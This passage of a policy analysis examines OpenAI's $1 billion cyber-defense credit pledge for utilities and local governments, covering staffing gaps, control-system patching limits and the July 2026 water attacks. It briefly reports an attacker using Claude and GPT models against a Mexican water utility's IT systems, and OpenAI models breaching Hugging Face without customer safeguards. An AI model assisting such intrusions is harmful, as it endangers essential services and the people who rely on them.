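In the open-source program, too, the dollar figure was a poor measure of benefit. OpenAI listed $17 million in both August and November, but over that period the number of its fixes that maintainers had accepted into their projects rose from 143 to 458.

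Anthropic's commitments are smaller but easier to interpret. In April, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to 11 partner organizations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). An even split would have given each about $2 million, four times what OpenAI's pledge would give each of 2,000 organizations. Most of the named partners were large companies that could have paid for access themselves, whereas OpenAI's credits are meant for organizations with greater need.

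Anthropic also said that once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 for each million tokens the model reads and $125 for each million it writes. At those rates, $100 million pays for reading 4 trillion tokens or writing 800 billion. A small utility's $20,400 share of OpenAI's pledge would cover reading roughly 816 million tokens or writing about 163 million, which is a lot of analysis for an office with a few computers. OpenAI's models may cost more or less than Anthropic's, but a small utility would probably run out of staff to deal with the findings before it ran out of credits.

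In August, Anthropic added a $35 million fund for open-source security, also in credits, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). That brought its announced credits to $135 million, a little over an eighth of OpenAI's figure. Anthropic had also donated $4 million directly, $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Both groups support open-source software and can use donations to pay people. OpenAI did not say that any of its $1 billion would go to such donations.

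Public funding for the same purpose is small by comparison. According to EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative*, the agency made $9 million available in fiscal 2025 to help midsize and large drinking water systems protect themselves against natural hazards, extreme weather and cyberattacks. OpenAI's pledge is 111 times that amount at face value, and more than 30 times at an assumed cost of $300 million. The two sums are not interchangeable, though, because credits can't protect a pump from flooding.

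### Credits or cash

OpenAI's reasons for hurrying suggest a case for credits over cash, though it did not compare the two when it announced the pledge. If attackers will soon have much better tools, defenders need help within months. OpenAI can add credits to an approved account without waiting for a town to hire someone or choose a supplier. OpenAI says the teams that accepted its summer offer to water systems reviewed code, developed patches and confirmed fixes while water service continued.

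Credits also go directly toward access that is scarce, since OpenAI decides who may use Daybreak Red and a town with a cash grant could not simply buy it. Errol Weiss, the health-sector security chief who welcomed the pledge in Cybersecurity Dive, said subsidized access could take essential security capabilities to the "last mile", meaning the hospitals and health organizations that need them most.

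Both arguments have limits. OpenAI must still verify each applicant and promises no timeline, so credits may not arrive as fast as they could. The scarce part of Daybreak Red is OpenAI's permission to use it, which the company could give a qualified defender without a subsidy. The credits matter to defenders who have permission but can't afford to use the service.

A better argument for credits is that OpenAI can give more in credits than in cash at the same cost. If running the models costs 30% of list price, $300 million would pay for either $300 million in grants or $1 billion of free usage. A recipient is better off with credits if each dollar of usage is worth more than 30 cents to it, or more than 67 cents at the higher cost estimate. A software team that was about to buy the same service would value the credits at nearly their full price, but a rural water district that needs a technician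 might value them at less than 30 cents on the dollar.

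## Whether AI access helps organizations without security staff

The main practical objection to the pledge was that many of its intended recipients have no one to use the free credits. The objection depends on the difference between what a tool can do (capability) and the staff, time and authority an organization has to act on the tool's output (capacity).

The Next Web argued that access alone would change little, because most of the organizations on OpenAI's list have few or no security staff and someone has to read a model's findings, check them and act on them. It gave the example of a rural water authority that receives a better scanner but "still has the same two engineers".

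Axios went further, writing in the "Reality check" at the end of its launch story that even expanded services and training would not solve all the security problems that have troubled critical infrastructure for decades. Many organizations also need more workers who understand the physical systems they protect. OpenAI could address The Next Web's criticism by supplying enough help with its models, but that would not give a waterworks another engineer who knows the plant.

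The concern predated the pledge. In May, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a newsletter, reported that state and local bodies would probably lack the people and money to fix everything the new models found, and so were not rushing to get access. But it also reported that senior security officials from more than a dozen states had written to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, urgently asking to join their tests of new models. Both reports can be true, since a state with a security office can use a model that would be of little help to a village without one.

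### How many recipients lack security staff

The staffing figure that circulated in coverage of the pledge came from StateScoop. As evidence about local governments, it reported that 80% of respondents to "a 2024 survey" had fewer than five dedicated security employees. The survey was the 2023 edition of an annual self-assessment. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), which also runs MS-ISAC, published the results in *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review Sees Record Participation, Highlights Key Challenges* (2024).

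The 80% refers to all 4,210 participants, including state agencies, tribal governments and school districts. According to StateScoop's *Local governments need more cyber funding, report finds*, written when the results came out, more than 3,000 of them were local governments. Even if every other participant had fewer than five security employees, roughly 70% of the local governments would also need to have fewer than five for the overall figure to reach 80%. StateScoop's later description was therefore imprecise but not badly misleading.

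More importantly, "fewer than five" covers everything from zero to four. A small city with four security specialists could probably make good use of Daybreak, while a village with none might be unable to complete the application. The survey was also voluntary, and towns with nobody to fill in a security questionnaire were less likely to take part, so it may understate the shortage.

About 30% of the local governments in the same review either did no cybersecurity work or relied on informal, improvised processes. Tyler Scarlotta, who manages member programs at CIS, told StateScoop that a city or county office may have a single IT or security employee, whose day-to-day tasks leave little time to formalize security practices.

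A more encouraging survey by the Public Technology Institute, which works with local-government technology staff, found that 67% of local governments had a dedicated cybersecurity leadership role in 2024, up from 52% a year earlier, StateScoop reported. The two surveys are compatible because a county with one security manager counts toward both the 67% and the 80%. Together they suggest that many local governments have somebody to read a model's output, but that this person has few or no colleagues.

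Some rural towns and school districts have no dedicated security staff. Randy Rose, vice president of security operations and intelligence at CIS, told Axios that the person in charge of IT there might also be the school nurse or the town clerk's grandson. He did not say how common such arrangements are. He made the remark in May, months before CIS announced its partnership with OpenAI, so he was not commenting on the pledge.

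Water utilities have a similar problem. More than 97% of the country's 156,000 public water systems serve fewer than 10,000 customers, according to Microsoft's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*, and many of these have minimal IT or security staff. The 156,000 figure is broader than EPA's count of 49,000, which covers only community systems.

The Next Web's argument applies best to small towns and small water systems, and its premise is weaker for other groups on OpenAI's list. Large electric utilities can afford security teams. An open-source maintainer may have no security colleagues but is a programmer, and can usually judge whether a proposed fix is sound. Maintainers had accepted hundreds of OpenAI's fixes by November, which suggests that an organization without security staff can use a model's output if it is a finished fix for something its people already understand.

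### What the pledge's supporters expect

Errol Weiss, the health-sector security chief, told Cybersecurity Dive that subsidized access can help bring security tools the "last mile" to hospitals. In telecommunications, the last mile is the final stretch of cable to a customer's house, and is often the most expensive to build.

Weiss was talking about who gets good defensive tools. Large companies get them first, and a small hospital may never get them. A subsidy can fix that if price is the obstacle, but it does less for a hospital where nobody has time to use the tools it already owns. Weiss may well have had more than credits in mind, since he said only that access "can help", and Cybersecurity Dive reported that health-sector defenders would also work with OpenAI to learn to use the models.

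Brian Calkin, chief technology and innovation officer at CIS, was more enthusiastic. He said in a statement quoted by StateScoop that "AI has the potential to be a game changer" at a time when state and local defenders face a growing threat. He told Cybersecurity Dive that the ease of AI-assisted attacks is a serious problem for state and local governments, which are "among the most targeted and least resourced organizations in the country".

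Calkin said the pilot that CIS is running with OpenAI would help show how AI can help organizations make smarter decisions, respond faster and concentrate on the most important risks. He did not claim to know that AI would work for these organizations. CIS has reason to speak well of its own pilot, so his optimism counts for less than an outsider's would. Calkin and Rose do agree with The Next Web about staffing. If they differ from it at all, it is over how much of a short-staffed team's work a model can do.

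Calkin's hope is plausible because a model can save labor as well as find flaws. Suppose a scanner reports 300 possible flaws in a county's systems, and the county's only IT employee needs 20 minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 100 hours, so the employee will probably never do it. If a model checks all 300 and picks out the ten most serious, the employee can review those in an afternoon.

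Ten fixes remain, and for these the employee may need to get permission to restart a system that residents use, find money for a replacement, or call the company that wrote the software. A model can draft the request but can't approve it. Operators of pumps and breakers have other reasons to be careful about changes.

More findings can also make things worse for an organization that has not done the basics. Chris Grove, director of cybersecurity strategy at Nozomi Networks, told Axios that adding AI to "crappy cybersecurity" produces "a whole lot of crappy cybersecurity problems to solve". His company sells security products for industrial systems, so he has an interest in how utilities spend their money. Still, many local bodies lack an equipment inventory or multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and they could start on both without a frontier model.

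### Whether training and outside experts can fill the gap

OpenAI accepted much of the objection when it announced the pledge. It wrote that defenders also need training and support to make good use of a capable model, and it offered both. This is a good answer to anyone who described the pledge as access alone, though how good depends on the amount of human help, which OpenAI has not specified.

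Training can teach a town's only IT employee to use Daybreak, but using it adds to that person's work. Having a partner company operate it could help more. On its page for prospective partners, OpenAI describes managed services in which trained partner staff "remain hands-on-keyboard and customers receive the outcome". A water district could have the partner run the model, discard false alarms and explain what to fix, without employing a security analyst.

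If such services were available and affordable to small organizations, the two engineers The Next Web described would no longer have to read the scanner's output themselves, though they would still have to decide what to change and when. Many small utilities already depend on outside IT companies, so the arrangement would be familiar.

OpenAI plans to reach local governments partly through the pilot with MS-ISAC. Participants will use OpenAI's models to find, confirm and rank flaws and to help repair them. OpenAI promised them practical help as well as training, and aims to develop an approach that others can repeat. The Center for Internet Security said it would recruit organizations that vary in size, region and security experience, and would publish guidance and lessons learned.

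Neither partner disclosed the number of participants, their names, the pilot's budget or how they would judge its results. The choice of measures matters because a state agency with an established security team might do well with Daybreak while a village with none made no progress, and an average would hide the difference. To test The Next Web's argument, CIS would need to report separately on organizations with no security staff. Counting the hours that trainers and participants put in would also help, because another town could not repeat a success that depended on weeks of free expert help.

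MS-ISAC is a sensible choice of partner, since it has worked with local governments for two decades. But it has lost much of its own capacity. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the federal government withdrew about $1 million in funding in February 2025, which effectively closed a subgroup on election security, and another $10 million in March. The remaining federal funding ended when the government's agreement with CIS expired on September 30, 2025. The Trump administration called the services redundant, which CIS and independent experts disputed.

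The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described the expiry as the agreement's "planned end" and part of a move to support local governments directly. It pointed to grants, free vulnerability scans and regional advisers who give hands-on help. A CISA employee told Cybersecurity Dive anonymously that the agency would have "nothing new" to offer soon to make up for the free services MS-ISAC had provided.

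MS-ISAC turned to membership fees to replace the money. The lowest fee, for organizations with annual budgets under $25 million, was $1,495. Robert Beach, the technology chief of Cocoa, Florida, and a member of MS-ISAC's executive committee, warned that the local governments most in need of the help would find it hardest to pay. By June 2026, membership had fallen from 18,574 organizations to 5,618, a drop of about 70%, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies there also lost access.

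In *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community*, from the first half of 2026, Carlos Kizzee, the CIS executive in charge of MS-ISAC's strategy, celebrated the 5,000th member under the paid model as proof of the center's value. He was counting from the start of the new fees, not from the old free membership. The 70% drop probably overstates the loss of actual use, since CIS said it began by removing members that used few of its services. The drop is still a large loss for an organization whose warnings depend on reports from its members.

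Because of the loss, CIS cut staff at MS-ISAC and replaced a welcome session led by a person with a self-guided tour of a web portal. "We just don't have as many people", said its chief executive, John Gilligan. CIS may therefore struggle to give many small towns personal help with an AI model during the pilot, unless OpenAI pays for the staff or sends its own. The loss also means that many of the poorest towns are no longer members. CIS could still invite some of them, because it said the pilot would include MS-ISAC members but did not limit it to them.

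There are signs of recovery. The National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026) reported that sixteen states now pay for memberships covering every level of government within them. The Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* announced that local governments can use federal cyber grants for their membership fees, which the federal government had forbidden in August 2025. The center also gives free or discounted membership to some of the smallest jurisdictions, though in June only 254 of the 1,592 in the lowest fee tier received it.

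### A trial of hands-on help for water utilities

From 2023 to 2025, the nonprofit Cyber Readiness Institute and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, ran a Microsoft-sponsored pilot that gave small water and wastewater utilities free security help and a coach. The pilot tested the idea behind OpenAI's reply, that support can turn free tools into better security, though it did not involve AI models.

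Each utility named a "Cyber Leader", who did not need a technical background. The Cyber Leader took a free online course on passwords and multifactor authentication, software updates, deceptive emails and safe file storage, and wrote a plan for responding to an attack. The institute estimated that the course would take about an hour a week for six weeks. A coach met the Cyber Leader regularly, free of charge, to answer questions.

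The organizers hoped to engage up to 200 small and medium-sized utilities. They telephoned more than 1,000, but few of those started the course, which was designed to take about six hours. In all, 113 utilities expressed interest, 72 began and 43 finished, so about 40% of those that began did not finish. Completion rates were similar for small, medium and large systems, which suggests that lack of time is not a problem only for the smallest.

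Microsoft reported that coaching made a dramatic difference, with 76.7% of coached utilities finishing, compared with 23.3% of those that worked alone. These percentages can't be completion rates. Twelve utilities chose to work without a coach, and 60 had one. If 76.7% of those 60 had finished, that would be 46 utilities, but only 43 finished in total.

The percentages do fit exactly if they are shares of the 43 utilities that finished, of which 33 (76.7%) had a coach and ten (23.3%) did not. In that case, 33 of the 60 coached utilities finished (55%), compared with ten of the 12 that worked alone (83%). That would be the opposite of the result Microsoft reported and Cybersecurity Dive repeated. But twelve is a small group, and the utilities that turned down a coach may have been the ones most confident of managing without one, so the result would not show that coaches do harm.

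The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Resiliency for Water Utilities Pilot Interim Report* provides better evidence for coaching. It compared three of the institute's pilots. In the one with coaches, 72% of participants completed the program, compared with 11% and 41% in the two without. Each pilot had different participants, so the comparison is only suggestive. One person at a water utility said she had finished only because she felt accountable to her coach. A chatbot that explains the same material might not have that effect.

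Most of the utilities that told the institute why they were withdrawing said they lacked the time, and one Cyber Leader described a team "swamped with day-to-day operations". In the final feedback survey, 26 of the 57 respondents said a lack of security personnel might stop them from acting on what they had learned, 24 named a lack of funding and 13 a lack of guidance. One respondent was "the only employee". Training and expert advice can address the lack of guidance, the least common of these three obstacles, but they don't give a utility more staff of its own.

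The pilot trained 551 employees and contractors. More than 90% of survey respondents said they understood security basics better, and a similar share said they were likely to act on the training. At the East Rio Hondo Water Supply Corporation in southern Texas, which serves about 9,300 customers, a Cyber Leader with no previous security training taught the staff to recognize deceptive emails. These results come from the participants and organizers, and nobody measured whether the utilities had fewer break-ins or fixed more flaws.

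Jennifer Lyn Walker, who directs infrastructure cyber defense at the water sector's information-sharing center, found the pilot encouraging and said it showed that utilities would make the effort when they had effective help. Microsoft drew a similar conclusion and warned policymakers that "free" is not enough. The company said in its March post, *New findings show how hands-on support can improve water sector cybersecurity* (2026), that the program had become permanent. Kevin Morley of the American Water Works Association, a trade group, told Cybersecurity Dive that smaller systems benefit most from direct help putting security measures in place, particularly if they have old equipment.

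The pilot supports OpenAI's decision to work through an organization that local governments already trust. More than half of the utilities recruited by water-sector associations finished the course, compared with a third of those recruited in other ways. The pilot gives less support to OpenAI's timetable. OpenAI wants recipients to use $1 billion of help in six months, much of it for work more demanding than a lesson on passwords. The pilot began in 2023 and provided free coaches, and 35 utilities had completed the course by September 2024.

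## Whether the tools fit the control systems of water and power utilities

The most important machines at a waterworks are operational technology (OT), which utilities can seldom change quickly, however good a model is at finding flaws. This is another obstacle to OpenAI's timetable, and hiring more staff would only partly remove it.

### Why control systems are slow to change

Much of this equipment consists of programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that read sensors and switch machinery on and off. A controller at a water tower might start a pump when the level falls and stop it when the tank is full. The manufacturer supplies the controller's firmware, the basic software that makes the device work, and an engineer writes the control program, which contains the rules for that tower.

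According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *You Can't Patch a Running Plant*, owners of these controllers depend on the manufacturer's firmware for 15 to 30 years, cannot see its source code and cannot install security software on the device. Manufacturers may no longer offer any support for a significant share of the controllers in use.

When a patch does exist, the utility has to find a time to install it. An office computer can restart at lunchtime, but a controller may stop controlling its pump while it restarts. Utilities therefore save patches for maintenance windows, planned periods when the plant can manage without the equipment. *The Water-Sector Reckoning Is Here*, from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, adds that some changes require certifying the plant's safety again.

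A faulty change to a controller can also do more harm than a faulty update to a billing system. It could drain a tank or put too much chlorine in the water, rather than delay some invoices. CyberScoop quoted government guidance that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Its example was a model that misreads unusual sensor values and recommends a step that alters the chemical dose, which could happen even if every security control were working.

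Cybersecurity Dive wrote that the program would also help defenders stop malicious actions after a break-in, which goes further than OpenAI's own list of tasks, although OpenAI doesn't propose to let its models run a plant. Stopping such actions on an office network may mean disconnecting a laptop, but disconnecting a controller in a treatment plant could interrupt the process the defender is trying to protect, so someone who knows the plant needs to be involved in the decision.

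### Two specialists' objections to the pledge

In the security trade publication CSO Online's article *OpenAI targets small utilities with $1 billion cyber defense initiative*, two industrial-security consultants described limits on what the tools can do for utilities. Patrick Miller of Ampyx Cyber warned against overloading utilities with tools when they cannot make changes quickly. Gus Serino of I&C Secure said AI cannot assess the architecture of an operational technology (OT) system unless a person tells it what is there.

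An invented example illustrates Miller's concern. Suppose a plant can take its controllers out of service on four days a year, and its engineers can safely make and check four changes each day, or 16 a year. If a model raises the number of known flaws from 20 to 200, they can still make only 16 changes. The model helps if it picks 16 better flaws to fix, but it slows the engineers down if they have to spend their time sorting through the other 184.

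Utilities may face some of this overload even if they don't use Daybreak. The Cloud Security Alliance noted that 40 vendors, some of them in industrial automation, had early access to Anthropic's Mythos model. It expected many critical firmware patches to come out at once for devices that cannot go offline. Manufacturers have the source code, so a model that reviews code is more useful to them than to a water district, but the district still has to find time to install their patches.

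Serino's objection concerns an earlier step. A model cannot assess an architecture without data on which devices exist, how they connect and which ones can send commands to others. Old plants may have incomplete drawings, and their controllers cannot run software that would report on them. Robert Lee, chief executive of the OT security company Dragos, made a related argument in September 2026 in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, which urged operators to establish what is happening on their industrial networks before adopting AI. Dragos sells products for doing that.

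The SANS Institute, a security training organization, also found that in many OT incidents "no one knew what they were looking at", but its evidence came from Dragos's annual report, so it isn't independent support for Lee. Serino's basic point hardly needs a survey, because a model reading a utility's files won't detect a modem that a contractor installed in a pump house and never recorded.

A model could still speed up the survey by comparing old drawings, equipment lists and configuration files and flagging mismatches, so that an engineer knows which cabinets to open first. A large electric utility with good records would therefore get more from Daybreak than a village waterworks that relies on one operator's memory.

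### The attacks of July 2026

The attacks on US water systems in late July, five weeks before the pledge, are a practical test of these objections. They hit the kind of organization OpenAI listed first.

Cyberattacks targeted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota over two days, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. The University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) reported that controls at water towers and treatment plants were disrupted. Municipal Sewer & Water's *Cyberattacks target water systems in multiple states* (2026) counted nine more systems in Michigan.

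On July 30, the FBI and EPA said utilities in at least seven states, which they did not name, had reported incidents since July 27. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* cites later reports that put the total at a dozen or more states, including Georgia, South Dakota and New Jersey. The figure in the headline came from CISA, which said attackers had targeted more than 100 "internet-exposed systems" in the sector during July. That could mean more than 100 utilities, as the headline implies, or that many devices at fewer utilities. The count includes both attempted and successful attacks.

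The attackers reached controllers over the internet and changed the devices' network addresses and passwords, so operators could not monitor or control the equipment. The Hacker News (2026) reported that some utilities lost water pressure or had flooding. Most kept operating manually, though some shut down parts of their systems, and state officials said drinking water remained safe.

Officials did not agree publicly on who was responsible. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on July 31, five months into a military conflict between the US and Iran, that US intelligence agencies thought Iran was the likely culprit in Minnesota but had not reached a definite conclusion. In *Iran Cyberattacks Against Minnesota Water Systems*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quoted President Trump rejecting that explanation and blaming Minnesota's state government. According to the security company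 SOCRadar, no agency had formally attributed the activity described in the July 30 notice.

The attackers could reach the controllers from the open internet. Palo Alto Networks wrote that the attacks also relied on passwords nobody had changed and on networks with no barrier between the intruder and the equipment. It blamed a failure of basic security, not of patching, and said the attackers had not needed advanced tools. The company sells the kind of barrier it recommends, but the federal agencies gave much the same advice.

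### What Daybreak could have done

Of the tasks on OpenAI's list, finding vulnerabilities would probably have helped most. If a utility had given a model its firewall settings and a list of its internet addresses, the model could have identified controllers that anyone could reach from the internet. But CISA was already offering free vulnerability scans, so a utility did not need a frontier model for this.

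Reviewing legacy code would have done little to prevent the attacks. The utilities did not have the firmware's source code, and the attackers apparently did not need a hidden flaw in it. Code review might have been more useful afterward. At least one organization noticed differences between several sites and found that someone had altered its control programs. A model could explain to an operator what an unfamiliar line would make a pump do. Comparing the program with a clean backup would also show the change, if the utility had kept one.

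If the utility kept records of its network traffic, analyzing suspicious activity might have revealed earlier probing or which other sites the attackers had reached. It was less necessary for detecting the attack itself, because operators who have lost control of their equipment already know something is wrong.

The most urgent risk was obvious, and fixing it meant changing a network connection. A model could draft new firewall rules or turn a federal notice into instructions for a particular plant, but someone would still have to install the firewall, check that the pump responded and make sure the operator could reach it at night.

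Utilities could follow the federal advice without AI. CISA told operators to take exposed controllers off the internet immediately. ACWA's *Federal Agencies Alert Water Systems to Protect Against Cyberattacks* (2026), a notice from California's association of water agencies, summarized the FBI and EPA recommendations, which included secure gateways, firewalls and strong, unique passwords. The FBI (2026) also advised utilities to replace or isolate equipment that had reached the end of its life. If that would take time, it told them to add other protections and set a firm date for retiring the equipment.

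On April 7, EPA (2026) and three other federal agencies warned that Iranian-affiliated attackers were exploiting, and in some cases disrupting, commonly used OT at drinking water and wastewater systems. In July, more than 100 systems were still exposed. Some owners may not have seen the warning or realized that it applied to their equipment, and a model could help with that. Others may have known but lacked the money or a technician to fix the problem, and Daybreak credits would not have provided either.

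### Why Miller puts exposure before patching

Miller developed his argument on December 1 in Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*. He began with an alert CISA issued the day before about attack tools that use AI agents. CISA said the tools made attacks faster and more numerous but did not change the tactics or vulnerabilities behind them. Miller wrote that the usual response is to patch faster, which has never been possible for control systems.

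Miller therefore recommended putting control systems behind a single managed entry point and treating that barrier "as if it's the whole job". An owner can decide whether a controller is reachable from the internet, but cannot control when an attacker builds a new tool or a manufacturer issues a patch. In support, Miller cited a CISA directive that ranks vulnerabilities by four questions. In his reading, exposure is the only one the owner controls.

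He cited a count of 134,000 exposed industrial control hosts by Censys, which scans the internet. The figure doesn't show how many belong to US utilities or control anything important. The July attacks are stronger evidence for his view, because taking the controllers off the internet would have closed the route the attackers used, even if none of the old firmware flaws had been fixed.

This also challenges OpenAI's idea of a defender's window, which depends on fixing old flaws before attackers exploit them. A plant that can patch only a few times a year won't manage that, however early its defenders start. They can finish the work Miller proposes, but they need a network engineer for it more than an AI model.

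Isolation can be difficult too. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, said in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026) that some old systems can't be separated from the rest of the network "without creating serious operational problems". His objection applies more to dividing up the network inside a plant than to taking a controller off the public internet, since staff can keep remote access through a secure gateway. But a small utility may need outside help to set up the gateway without cutting off its own operator.

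A barrier at the edge also doesn't stop an attacker who enters through office IT systems. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reported that Dragos and Gambit Security found an unidentified attacker using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models in a campaign against Mexican government bodies, including Monterrey's water utility. The attacker used the models in compromised IT systems, and Dragos warned that such tools were speeding up attempts to reach operational technology (OT).

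The internal network matters in that kind of attack. The SANS Institute wrote that attackers moved quickly from entry to impact where networks had few internal barriers, and that intrusions were slower and easier to manage in better-designed networks. It attributed the difference to network structure, not to tools or staffing. This is awkward both for OpenAI, which is offering tools, and for those who see more staff as the main answer.

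Daybreak could be useful for protecting a utility's email, billing system, remote-access gateway and office computers. These are easier to patch than the utility's controllers, and an attacker may pass through them on the way to the plant. If a model finds a weakness there, the utility can help protect a pump by fixing it, without touching the pump's controller.

### The case for using AI in OT

OpenAI's own evidence comes from the help it offered after the July attacks. In its announcement, OpenAI said that teams had used this help to review system configurations as well as code, and to confirm fixes while the water systems kept operating. Configuration review was the right task because the July weakness was in how the systems were set up. If OpenAI's account is accurate, some useful work can also be done without interrupting the water supply.

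OpenAI did not name the utilities, say how many took part or describe what they fixed. A patch to a website and a change to a pump controller would both fit its description, but only the controller change would answer Miller. The phrase "while water systems remained operational" could refer to work on office computers, copies of settings or live equipment. An account from one of the utilities of how many controllers it changed and how long that took would be much better evidence.

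West Yost's *AI Guardrails #4*, a post by a water-engineering consultancy, made a more modest case. Many smaller utilities have no security operations center, a team that watches for attacks, so imperfect analysis by an AI model, "used thoughtfully", might be better than what they have now. That comparison is fair for a utility that would otherwise have no analysis, but the benefit depends on how operators respond to the model's warnings. Checking a mistaken warning takes an hour, but if an operator changes a controller because of it, the town could lose water pressure.

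Doing without AI may also become riskier. Attackers used to be discouraged by having to learn how specialized, unfamiliar OT equipment worked. Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, reported experts' view that AI is lowering that barrier while giving defenders new ways to secure the same equipment. An operator who did not write a plant's control program could use a model to understand it, just as an attacker could. This is compatible with the views of Serino, who required that a person first tell the model what is there, and Miller, who was concerned about how many changes a utility could make afterward.

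### Two plans that begin with the plant

Three days before the pledge, the White House's national cyber director announced Project Watershed 250, a pilot to protect water systems, with Texas as the first state. Texas Cyber Command, a state agency, promised participating utilities comprehensive assessments, hands-on help with repairs and "emerging defensive measures" in *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot*. It also plans to map needs and vulnerabilities across the sector.

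This order of work addresses Serino's objection better than handing out model access, because an assessment can establish what equipment a plant has. Hands-on repair also helps with the step where Miller expects utilities to get stuck. But Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems and 3,000 wastewater plants. The agency did not announce a budget, a timetable or a number of participants, so its promises are as hard to evaluate as OpenAI's.

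The two programs could complement each other. Texas Cyber Command invited vendors to take part. An assessor who has listed a plant's equipment could give the list to a model and ask which devices are most at risk. OpenAI's pilot with MS-ISAC combines access with hands-on assistance, so it is closer to the Texas plan than the credits alone would be. In a CyberScoop opinion article, *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems*, Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky (2026) favored stronger defenses at large utilities, hands-on help for small ones and federal support for both.

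In November, the Operational Technology (OT) Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, took a broader view in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*. The paper drew on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and made 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. They cover basic security, using AI to defend OT, and keeping services running during a disruption. The coalition wants AI developers to work more closely with government and operators, so it is not opposed to programs like Daybreak.

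According to The IT Nerd, the coalition also asked for safer product designs, protection for equipment that cannot be patched and more money for operators with few resources. Equipment makers would have to make the designs safer, and public budgets would probably have to cover much of the rest. OpenAI's credits can't replace an obsolete controller, though they can support the coalition's recommendations on AI.

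The last group covers manual operation, which is missing from Daybreak's list. The coalition cited a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organizations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. Most of the utilities attacked in July kept running by hand, which is a large part of why the damage was small. A longer attack could exhaust a small crew that has to drive between pumps and tanks. The remedies are mostly practice, spare parts and staff who know how to open the valves by hand.

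Strand called the coalition's recommendations "great advice" that utilities needed 15 or 20 years ago. He complained that people who write such reports often don't understand how hard it is to replace or isolate old equipment while it is supplying a town. The same complaint applies to a list of tested fixes from Daybreak if nobody has asked the plant's operators whether and when they can install them.

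## OpenAI's commercial interest and the risk of dependence

A utility with enough staff and suitable equipment would still have to decide how far to rely on OpenAI. Some coverage questioned the company's motive, because OpenAI is offering protection against a danger that its own products increase. The Next Web also pointed to what amounts to supplier dependence, in which an organization's defenses rely on one company's products, prices and terms. These objections are separate, because a company's motive doesn't determine how hard it is for customers to leave.

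### Whether OpenAI profits from a danger it helps create

The argument about OpenAI's motive is that AI is making attacks on essential services more dangerous, that OpenAI's products are part of the reason, and that OpenAI gains by offering the remedy. Mak and The Next Web made most of this argument, but no critic made all of it.

The claim about AI has good support. OpenAI makes it too, and CISA's November alert about AI attack tools supports it. In its launch story, Axios expected AI to worsen security problems that infrastructure operators have had for decades. But AI explains only part of the danger, since whoever attacked US water systems in July did not need advanced tools.

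It is harder to establish how much OpenAI contributes to the danger. An attacker used its GPT models, along with Anthropic's Claude, in the campaign whose targets included Monterrey's water utility. The Hugging Face breach showed that OpenAI's models could break into a real company, but those models were running without the safeguards that apply to customers. Neither case shows how much safer a town's water utility would be if OpenAI had never built these models.

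One reply is that other developers would raise the threat anyway. Axios reported that OpenAI and its closest rivals had largely restricted their models' most advanced cyber abilities, but that rapid progress in open-weight models was raising fears that AI-enabled attacks would come sooner. If attackers will soon have capable tools whatever OpenAI does, utilities need help regardless of who is to blame.

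That is a good argument for helping utilities now. It does less to clear OpenAI of responsibility, because it depends on the assumption that open-weight developers would have moved as fast without OpenAI. Competitors learn from the methods that leading companies publish and can train on the output of those companies' models, so a leading company may speed up its competitors' progress.

If open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, as Brockman estimated, a utility could use one instead of Daybreak. Hugging Face used one to investigate its own breach. A large power company might manage this, but a village waterworks is unlikely to have the hardware or staff.

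### What OpenAI stands to gain

OpenAI's commercial interest is clearest in its approach to power companies. Mak reported for Politico that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met utility executives in Colorado Springs on September 9, six days after the pledge. They met at the annual meeting of the Edison Electric Institute, a trade group for investor-owned power companies. Duke Energy, Exelon, Southern Company and NextEra Energy attended.

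According to OpenAI, Altman explained how the company was trying to stop people from using the most advanced models against the grid, and discussed working with the four companies to improve their defenses through Daybreak. None of the four answered Politico's requests for comment, so it is unclear how they received the offer.

These are among the country's largest power companies, and unlike a rural water district, they could become paying customers. John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of global energy policy, told Politico that utilities differ from big banks because "they cannot decide to spend a lot of money on technology". That limit helps explain why OpenAI would offer a subsidy, but it also matters to OpenAI as a company with products to sell.

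The talks were more than a sales campaign. In July, OpenAI had hosted security chiefs from a dozen large utilities to discuss the grid's resilience. S&P Global reported that the Trump administration had contacted the industry earlier in the year, when AI developers seemed close to releasing models that could help either defenders or attackers. According to Michael Coe, an industry security official, the government urged power companies and developers to discuss the consequences for energy with each other.

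OpenAI also needs electricity. In *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program*, published on November 2, the company said its future data centers would reduce their demand when the grid was under strain. It is starting with a planned campus in Georgia. Its agreement with Georgia Power includes cutting demand there by up to 1,000 megawatts, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Grid Protectors Program to Ease Strain on U.S. Power Grid* (2026).

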